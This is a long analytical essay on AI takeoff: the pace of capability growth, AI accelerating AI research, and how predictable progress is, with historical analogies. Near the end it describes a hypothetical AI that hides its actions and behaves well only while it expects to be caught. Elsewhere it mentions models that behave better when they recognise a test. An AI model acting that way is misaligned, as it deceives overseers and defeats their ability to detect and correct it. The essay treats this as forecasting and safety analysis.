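| 5th | 4.9 months | 32 | 40.4 |
| 10th | 7 weeks | 1,024 | 53.6 |
| 15th | 16 days | 32,768 | 57.9 |
| 20th | 5 days | about 1 million | 59.3 |

The first three doublings take 29 months, while the eighteenth, nineteenth and twentieth together take about 20 days. The formula goes to infinity at month 60, which no real quantity can do, so something must slow the growth before then. The formula does not show what or when. An observer at month 29 would have seen smooth growth and would be right to call it continuous.

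A process like this can arise if AI does the research that improves AI. Suppose each doubling of the total research on algorithms doubles their efficiency r times. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that algorithms twice as efficient yield twice as much research a month. Then each doubling in efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last and progress slows. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. The curve in the table corresponds to an r of about 1.5.

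Davidson's 2023 estimate of this number was 1.25, although he called part of the data behind it shaky. The simple calculation also leaves out two of the factors that he says slow progress. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and experiments need chips, which better algorithms cannot produce. People who expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone disagree with sceptics mainly about how much these factors slow progress.

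In a sample calculation that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Davidson supposes that 20,000 researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, and that the next doublings will be 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives. A doubling then needs 4 million researcher-years. But if a company has enough chips to train an AGI, a tenth of them could run about 100 million copies of it. Sharing the work among the copies gives a doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson's own figure is about a month. If most of the copies have to wait for experiments to finish, the doubling takes far longer. Astral Codex Ten found that setting either of the two brakes to an extreme value in Davidson's model removed the explosion, but thought that such values would not match what economists observe elsewhere.

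Anyone who infers from gradual progress that there will be plenty of time therefore needs a limit on the slope as well as continuity. In practice, this limit is a shortest possible doubling time. If a measure can never double in less than D months, then going from level A to level B takes at least D × log₂(B/A) months. With a limit of four months, a 32-fold gain takes at least 20 months wherever it starts. The curve in the table has no such limit. Its first 32-fold gain takes 40 months, but the one that ends with the twentieth doubling takes six weeks. Continuity doesn't imply a value for D, which has to come from a practical constraint, such as the months needed to train a large model or build a chip factory, or from a rule that developers obey. Past doubling times don't establish D, because later ones could be shorter.

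### How fast capability has been growing

The most widely used measure of speed is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to attempt well over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human times. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

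METR has published several doubling times, which differ mainly in the period they cover. Its first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months for the period since 2019. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. A measure that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth.

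Later estimates of the doubling time have settled near four months, or about eightfold growth a year. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's horizon at 80 per cent success doubles every 4.2 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four. These estimates draw on much the same data, so they are not three independent measurements.

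The newest points on METR's graph are the least reliable. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) explains the effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may therefore be noise.

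The data so far don't show whether doubling times will keep shrinking. METR's 2025 paper found that an exponential, which has a constant doubling time, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the kind of curve in the table. That comparison used models released up to March 2025. Since then the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, which could be a single switch to a faster exponential or the early part of a curve whose doublings keep getting shorter. On the curve in the table, the doubling time would fall from seven months to four within two to three doublings, so a few models with wide error bars can't distinguish the two possibilities.

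METR addressed the shortage of hard tasks in November 2026 with an update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A four-month doubling time thus describes progress on work that a computer can check, and progress on other work may be faster or slower.

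### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The accelerating curve requires each generation of AI to shorten the wait for the next. By the companies' own figures, AI does a growing share of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and a larger share of the work does not by itself show that better models are arriving sooner.

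The best evidence on pace comes from METR, an outside group that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It interviewed staff and examined Anthropic's computing use, staffing and test scores, including those of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be moving about 20 per cent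 faster than before without AI's help, instead of 100 per cent faster.

The estimate is sensitive to the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models alone could support the argument that one model, Mythos, caused a one-time jump and the rate otherwise stayed the same. That argument is much harder to make once unreleased models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have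 been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the evidence was often open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

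80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's scores as following a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A feedback loop, in which each model does more of the work on the next, should instead make the line keep bending upwards. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This pattern fits a loop that is getting stronger, but one year of data from one company is too little to rule out a single step up in the growth rate. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

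OpenAI's figures look less dramatic. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the company's results for coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work on their own. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks they completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also calculated that the leading models had gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch index since August 2025, about a sixth faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024.

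The investor and writer Ramez Naam thinks that figures like these refute the forecasts of an imminent explosion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that METR's tasks are tidy and mechanically scored, whereas real work is messy. OpenAI's results support him on the level of ability. Its agents reached a 50 per cent success rate on real research tasks only at lengths of roughly two to four hours or less, while METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model it tested in March. Naam also claims that the length of real task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is the stronger challenge to the forecasts, because ability that starts low can still double quickly. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they began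 to delegate harder work, the figures understate the growth.

Staff impressions are a poor way to settle the question. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates very little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey in May, citing its small sample, its framing and earlier research showing that people judge such effects badly.

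Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, the company might move only twice as fast. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. Making AI's part instantaneous would raise the overall speed-up to only about 2.2 times. Any further speed-up would require AI to take over more of the other 45 per cent. At OpenAI, that remainder includes most of the main ideas behind its recent models, which researchers still credited largely to people. Staff also thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, although one was not at all sure this would last.

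## Predictability: what can be forecast, and how far ahead

Whether AI progress is predictable depends on what is being forecast, who is forecasting it, how far ahead they are looking, and how much error is acceptable. A developer that can see its own partly trained models may predict next month's test score to within a few points, while an outsider predicting next year's score may be off by thirty.

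Predictability usually depends most on what is being forecast. Suppose a company is about to train a larger model. Its engineers could forecast the model's aggregate score, meaning its average over many tests. They could forecast whether it will have a particular skill, such as writing a working attack on a bank's software. They could forecast the date when some model, theirs or a rival's, first has that skill. Or they could forecast behaviour, such as whether a model with the skill will attack a bank without being asked.

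### Smooth averages and surprising skills

The easiest thing to forecast about a language model is its loss in predicting the next word. On logarithmic axes, loss falls in a nearly straight line over several orders of magnitude as developers add computation, data and parameters. This regularity, called a scaling law, lets developers estimate the loss of a large training run from smaller ones.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this regularity with the way individual skills appear. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, for example, rose from 8 per cent with 13 billion parameters to 80 per cent with 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, while the full model, with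 280 billion, scored 60. The models' loss did not indicate when either skill would appear.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than one day's. Any single task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so the model's performance on that task can change quickly while its overall performance changes slowly. They also point out that companies build large models quickly because the predictable loss makes training runs look like safe investments, but find it hard to anticipate what releasing the models will do because the models' skills are unpredictable.

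In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI found that overall performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. Using eleven kinds of language model, he extrapolated test results across a tenfold increase in training computation. His forecasts of the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. His forecasts for individual tasks were off by an average of 18 points, though they still beat chance. An error of 18 points is large in practice. If the forecast for a task is 40 per cent, the true score might well be 22 per cent, meaning the model fails about four times in five, or 58 per cent, meaning it usually succeeds.

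Averaging helps because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. If the errors were independent, averaging about two dozen tasks would shrink a typical error of 18 points to about 4. Owen found an error of 6 points for the average, so most of the error seems to cancel, but some seems to be shared across tasks, as would happen if a new model were better than expected at nearly everything.

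Later work has improved on these figures over moderate distances. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted a law called Farseer to the losses of small models and used it to predict the losses of larger ones. The largest had 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of any model in the fit. The average error was 0.50 per cent, against 2.68 per cent for the Chinchilla law, a widely used formula from 2022. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted test accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the computation of those it fitted, with an average error below 3 points. It fitted only models that scored at least five points above random guessing, because weaker results were too noisy, so its method works for skills that have already begun to show.

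*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead such forecasts work. It predicted the results of the model trained with the most computation from models trained with less. The forecasts were useful when some of those models had at least about a hundredth of the top model's training computation. When they all had less, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold gap is a little under three years of progress, and a 6.7-fold gap is just over one.

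All these studies assume that the larger model uses the same recipe as the smaller ones, but companies keep changing their recipes. Many now follow the initial training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used the learning curves of models with up to 32 billion parameters to predict the curve of one with 72 billion. The prediction fitted well, but only after two of its numbers were set using the larger model's own results, so nobody could have made it before training that model.

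### Skills that small models lack

The hardest skills to forecast are those at which every small model fails, because scores of zero show no trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the usual method can go wrong. The two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family solve almost none of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. An S-shaped curve fitted to those two models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly all of them, but it solved only 12 per cent.

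They got round this by making the test easier in small steps. A model receives part of a worked solution along with the problem, and the researchers vary how much they reveal. Even models that score zero without help score something with it. Accuracy then rises smoothly both with the amount of help and with the size of the model, and more help acts much like more size. Leaving out some adjustments for floors and ceilings, their formula is

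accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the share of the solution revealed, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ is an exchange rate between help and size. Suppose that revealing half of the solution is worth as much as ten times the computation. Then a small model's score with half the solution in front of it is an estimate of what a model trained with ten times the computation will score with no help at all.

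Very weak models can make little use of a partial solution. The researchers also tested Delphi, a series of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, on a set of school-level word problems. Delphi models with less than a tenth of the largest one's training computation solved at most 12 per cent of the problems even when they could see the whole worked solution. The researchers therefore tried another kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has the solution influences the weaker model's choice of each word, and H measures the strength of that influence. The largest Delphi model solved 25.9 per cent of the problems unaided. Using only models with at most a thousandth of its training computation, this version of the method predicted that figure to within 3 points, while the standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints cut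 the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The table sets these forecasts beside the earlier ones. The tests differ, so the errors are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Distance beyond the data | Equivalent time if computation grows fivefold a year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, average over many tasks | 10 times the computation | 1.4 years | 6 points |
| Owen, single tasks | 10 times | 1.4 years | 18 points |
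| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, test accuracy | Up to 6.7 times | 1.2 years | Under 3 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi with a stronger model's help | 1,000 times | 4.3 years | Under 3 points |

Hints can also reduce the number of attempts needed to compare weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested seven models that solved between 0.06 and 0.81 per cent of AIME problems. One hinted attempt per problem ranked the models as accurately as about five attempts without hints. This could save a lot of money on tests of dangerous abilities, since they estimate that a single attempt at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises costs $3,000 to $5,000. They have not yet tried hints on such tests. They also found that the "true" ranking of weak models may depend on the measure. On a harder test, ranking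 models by average success and by whether they succeed at least once in fifty tries gave almost unrelated orders.

The thousandfold forecast has several weaknesses. Delphi was the only one of the five families that its developers built as a series with one recipe. Luck in training also affected the forecasts, and with only one training run at most sizes the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The forecast relied on an outside model that did well on the problems. For the other four families, the researchers used one of the family's own models instead, and the forecasts were poor. The method also needs a test with a worked solution for each problem, so it can only forecast skills that somebody has already thought of. It could help a safety team predict when models will be able to design a particular kind of attack, but it is much less help with Soares's worry about abilities that nobody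 trained for and that may have no test.

### Forecasting behaviour

Forecasting what a model will do is harder than forecasting what it can do, partly because people can put almost anything into it. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs, so a product that seemed to have one purpose gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do. A developer can test a model for months without trying the input that causes its worst behaviour.

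Researchers have made some progress on estimating how often a known bad behaviour will occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the probability that each test question will draw out a particular harmful output. It then forecasts how many questions in real use will have a probability above a given level, even when no test question did. Engineers face the same problem when they estimate the worst flood in a century from thirty years of river records, and they solve it by studying how quickly floods become rarer as they get larger.

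The forecasts worked in every setting the researchers tried, but they depended heavily on the curve used for the extremes. A log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, moderately underestimated the worst cases, which made its estimate of the number of bad questions far too low. The approach also assumes that the questions in real use resemble those in the test, which is reasonable for a model that responds to each question separately but would fail for one that recognised tests and behaved better in them. It also forecasts the behaviour of an existing model, whereas the sharp left turn concerns how well alignment will hold up in a more capable one.

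### Dates, and the people who forecast them

Outsiders mostly forecast dates. In November 2021, Christiano gave an 8 per cent probability, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's leading contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded the forecasts in the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where he cautioned that the bet had little bearing on extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend in this area to extrapolate.

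In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Both men had thought this unlikely, and professional forecasters had thought it even less likely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups the same question. Specialists in the field gave the result an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting on general questions, gave it 2.3 per cent.

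Yudkowsky won the comparison but gained little evidence for his wider views. He had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result gave him one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. The result also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. With a slightly harder fifth problem, the same systems would have missed gold and everybody's forecast would have looked better. Christiano had worried beforehand that an easy set of problems could let an AI win gold, and he gave only a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

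Forecasts of progress in computer Go were better a few weeks ahead than two years ahead. In 2014 Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. Bostrom's extrapolation missed by about eight years because a large company had started to put serious effort into a game that small teams had worked on before. Forecasters on two public sites, who had seen AlphaGo beat the European champion, gave it about a 65 per cent chance on the eve of the match.

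These forecasts underestimated the speed of progress, but others have overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research in 2027. When Kokotajlo and Lifland graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario described. At that pace, a development expected after a year would take about a year and a half. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

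Forecasts of when general AI will arrive cannot be checked yet, but large shifts in them show that forecasters are not firmly committed to them. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, the median date for general AI moved about ten years closer after DeepMind announced Gato in 2022. Gato was a single model that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm, and many researchers found it unsurprising. Since such an announcement moved the date by a decade, the earlier date must have had little evidence behind it.

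By July 2026 the Metaculus median for the arrival of AGI was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to beat the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a demanding standard that accounts for some of the eighteen-year gap. The institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A gap this large could therefore arise without anyone having made a mistake in reasoning.

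### How measurement limits a forecast

A forecast can be no more precise than the measurements behind it. METR estimated in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower, a difference of about 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

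A government might want to know when AI will reach a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours when METR tested it, AI was about nine months away from that threshold. If its true horizon was 55 hours, AI had passed the threshold about two months earlier. Even a forecaster who knew the doubling time exactly could not tell the government whether AI had already reached 40 hours.

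Uncertainty about the growth rate adds to this. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 160-hour one, about a working month, requires 3.3 doublings. That would take thirteen months if the horizon doubled every four months, but METR's published doubling times, from 89 days to seven months, give a range of ten months to almost two years.

Some forecasts can be tested even when the measurements have wide uncertainty intervals. In METR's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of one hour. At METR's first estimate of the doubling time, seven months, the horizon would have reached 16 hours in the middle of 2027. METR measured a 16-hour horizon in March 2026, some fifteen months early. The interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the low end was almost nine months ahead of the trend, and the high end was more than two years ahead. The original trend was therefore too slow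 across the whole interval, but the size of the error is uncertain, and it is hard to plan around a trend that may be wrong by anything from nine months to two years.

### Choosing the measure beforehand

All the forecasts so far depend on someone having chosen a measure worth forecasting. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can choose one in time, because he expects people to find the smooth curves only afterwards. When Christiano asked him in 2021 whether one could measure how fast AI research was advancing, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis.

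Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the argument with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year while people can measure it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper about an improved test score in the year the IQ goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Once researchers work out the right measure, they see that the IQ grew at the same rate the whole time.

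Christiano answered that this makes Yudkowsky's view impossible to test, and that extrapolating trends has the better record. World output, computers and chess programs have followed fairly steady curves for decades. He also offered two measures in advance: how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, and how quickly results improve at constant spending. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting but saw no obvious connection with anything important. Christiano objected that someone who says events have proved him right must have said beforehand what he expected. Yudkowsky replied that he found most of the future hard to predict and was only refusing to rule things out.

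The forecasts reported above support Christiano on aggregate measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which people had chosen beforehand, has stayed close to its trend line since the slope changed. Time horizons also support him, because they kept growing roughly exponentially after METR introduced the measure in 2025, but their growth rate changed enough to make the forecast dates wrong.

Christiano's own guesses show the same weakness. In 2021 he suggested offhand that Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, might soon earn something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Four doublings would bring that to under $160 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion. Yudkowsky had declined to give a number for Codex, so nobody can score him on it. He was closer on the IMO, but a forecaster who mostly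 says that anything might happen will rarely be badly wrong, and is little help to someone who has to decide how long to prepare.

One defender of Christiano's view suggested choosing measures in advance by how much effort people put into improving them, since trends are more reliable when that effort is large and grows steadily. This explains some of the failures. Few people were working on Go programs before DeepMind arrived, and Christiano had noted that little money had gone into automated theorem proving. The rule explains less well why growth in time horizons sped up, because companies were already spending heavily to automate the work that time horizons measure.

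A trend can also fail when the conditions that produced it change. Until the late 1960s, rich countries seemed to face a stable tradeoff between inflation and unemployment. The economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued from a theory of how people form expectations that this relationship would not last. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which no extrapolation of the earlier trend would have predicted. Something similar could happen to AI if the systems begin to do most of the research that improves them, because every existing trend comes from a period in which people did that research.

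A theory can also predict a threshold that no trend reveals. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one further fission, but grows if it causes slightly more. Enrico Fermi's team could calculate how large a reactor had to be to cross that threshold before anyone had built one that did. Yudkowsky uses the same physics to argue that a small improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself could have a huge effect. But nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, so the comparison shows only that such a threshold is possible.

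Yudkowsky's point is strongest where behaviour depends on a threshold. He imagines an AI that steadily gets better at hiding its actions. While it can hide only 95 per cent of them, it behaves well because it expects its operators to catch it. Once it can hide everything, it stops behaving well. Its ability to hide could rise smoothly, and a forecaster who had tracked it for years could predict that rise perfectly. To forecast the change in behaviour, the forecaster would also need to know the level at which the AI would consider itself safe, and every observation before it reached that level would be of an AI behaving well.

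## Whether the three properties vary independently

An AI that gets steadily better at hiding its actions may still change its behaviour without warning, so continuous growth does not guarantee predictability. One way to test whether continuity, speed and predictability vary independently is to look for a case of every combination. If some combination could not occur, evidence about one property would sometimes be enough to determine another.

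Because a jump takes no time, speed here means the average rate of growth over an interval. A measure that stays at 10 for 49 years and jumps to 60 in the fiftieth has grown by an average of one point a year, which is slow, although all the growth came at once. In the table, "fast" means that the change took less than twenty years.

| Path | Average speed | Who could foresee it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
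| Gradual | Slow | Anyone who extended the trend | Ratings of chess programs, 1984–2018 |
| Gradual | Slow | Nobody, far ahead | Guns, fifteenth to nineteenth centuries |
| Gradual | Fast | Anyone who extended the trend | Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024 |
| Gradual | Fast | Nobody, with any accuracy | METR's time horizons, 2025–26 |
| Jump | Slow | Anyone who saw the plans | Tallest structure, from the pyramids to the Eiffel Tower |
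| Jump | Slow | Hardly anyone | Highest superconducting temperature, 1911–86 |
| Jump | Fast | Physicists, from about 1939 | Explosive power for weight, to 1945 |
| Jump | Fast | Few, if any | Powered flight, 1903–19 |

The Eiffel Tower shows that a jump can occur even when average growth is slow. Grace notes that after the Egyptian pyramids reached 146.5 metres, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, or anything more than a fifth taller until 1889. AI Impacts puts the tower, at about 300 metres, roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record heights. Yet record height grew by an average of only 3 or 4 centimetres a year from the pyramids to the tower. Nobody could have predicted the tower's height by extrapolation, but its engineers had settled it before they started building.

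Guns improved gradually. The arquebus of the fifteenth century did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later. AI Impacts found no jump in the rate of fire when breech-loading rifles arrived, because other guns already fired about as fast. Progress sped up greatly in the Industrial Revolution. An early gunsmith could safely have predicted that next year's guns would be much like this year's, but he could not have predicted the pace of the nineteenth century from his records.

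### Flight, bombs and superconductors

Powered flight came abruptly and took very little of the world's research effort. Within a few years the Wright brothers had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out how to control the machine. There were few intermediate machines between a glider and an aeroplane that others could have built first. The first aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet. Sixteen years later, in 1919, one could fly about 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, more than 8,000 times as far.

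Whether flight counts as a jump depends on the measure. The ability to fly under power started from zero, and AI Impacts leaves out measures of that sort. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, in 1956. The Wright Flyer could do about 30 miles an hour, and Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The 1919 flight across the Atlantic was a jump of more than a century in Atlantic travel, but many people expected it. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the crossing, and several teams were competing.

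Physicists could expect the jump in explosive power that came with the first nuclear weapons, though someone who had studied only earlier explosives could not. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But physicists had mostly considered such weapons plausible since about 1939, according to Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* She explains the jump by noting that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy for their weight as chemical ones, and that a chain reaction will not start without enough fissile material. A physicist who understood this could expect the first bomb to be enormously powerful without knowing when, or whether, anyone would build it.

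A commenter on Grace's post objected that feeble nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that it was still comparable to other nuclear weapons in power for its weight. The jump is much less clear in cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,000 a ton. The comparison is rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but someone who cared only about cost would have had little reason to call 1945 a jump.

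Progress in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, came with much less warning. The highest such temperature known in 1911 was 4.2 kelvin (K), or degrees above absolute zero. It rose slowly to 23.3 K by 1973 and stayed there until early 1986, when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's laboratory near Zurich found signs of superconductivity at 35 K in a copper oxide. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this as 26 years of progress at once. The average rise since 1911 had been 0.4 K a year.

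Many physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30 K. In Invention & Technology's *Understanding Superconductivity*, a physicist recalls asking Bernd Matthias, who had helped discover the best superconductors of the day, when the record might pass 77 K. Matthias doubted that they would see even 40 K in their lifetimes. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987), who broke the record, mention calculations on metallic hydrogen that had suggested superconductivity at about 100 K. But by 1985, after failures with nickel oxides, they had begun to wonder whether what they were looking for existed. Time magazine named the theorist Marvin Cohen among those who had predicted superconductivity in oxides two decades earlier, though that is far from predicting a record. Garisto (2023) recounts in *April 1986* that Bednorz and Müller's paper came out in June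 1986 and nobody cited it for the rest of the year.

The next jump was much larger but surprised specialists much less. In January 1987 a related compound superconducted at about 92 K, which AI Impacts counts as 140 years of progress. By then several groups were trying to reach 77 K, where liquid nitrogen can replace expensive liquid helium as a coolant, and one of them had already seen unstable signs of superconductivity at up to 100 K. The earlier, smaller jump had been the surprise because it showed researchers which kind of compound to investigate.

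### A proof from probability theory

People can argue about how to classify any historical case. Probability theory can show more exactly that the combinations are possible.

Brownian motion is a mathematical model of a random path. Over any period, the path moves by a random amount that does not depend on its past, and the typical size of the movement grows with the square root of the period. If it is 4 points over one month, it is 8 points over four months. The path has no jumps, but knowing its whole history would not help anyone predict whether it will go up or down next.

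A Brownian path can fall, so it is a poor match for a best score to date, which never does. The highest point the path has reached so far avoids this problem. It is also continuous, and nobody can forecast exactly how much it will rise next month.

A scheduled step is discontinuous but predictable. If a law raises the minimum wage from £10 to £12 an hour at midnight on 1 April, the wage never passes through £11, and employers know the new figure months ahead.

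Jumps in a Poisson process come without warning, even to an observer who knows the rate exactly, because the chance of a jump in any short period is constant, whatever has happened before. If jumps come once every three years on average, the chance of at least one in the next month is 1 − e^(−1/36), or 2.7 per cent, whether the last jump was yesterday or ten years ago.

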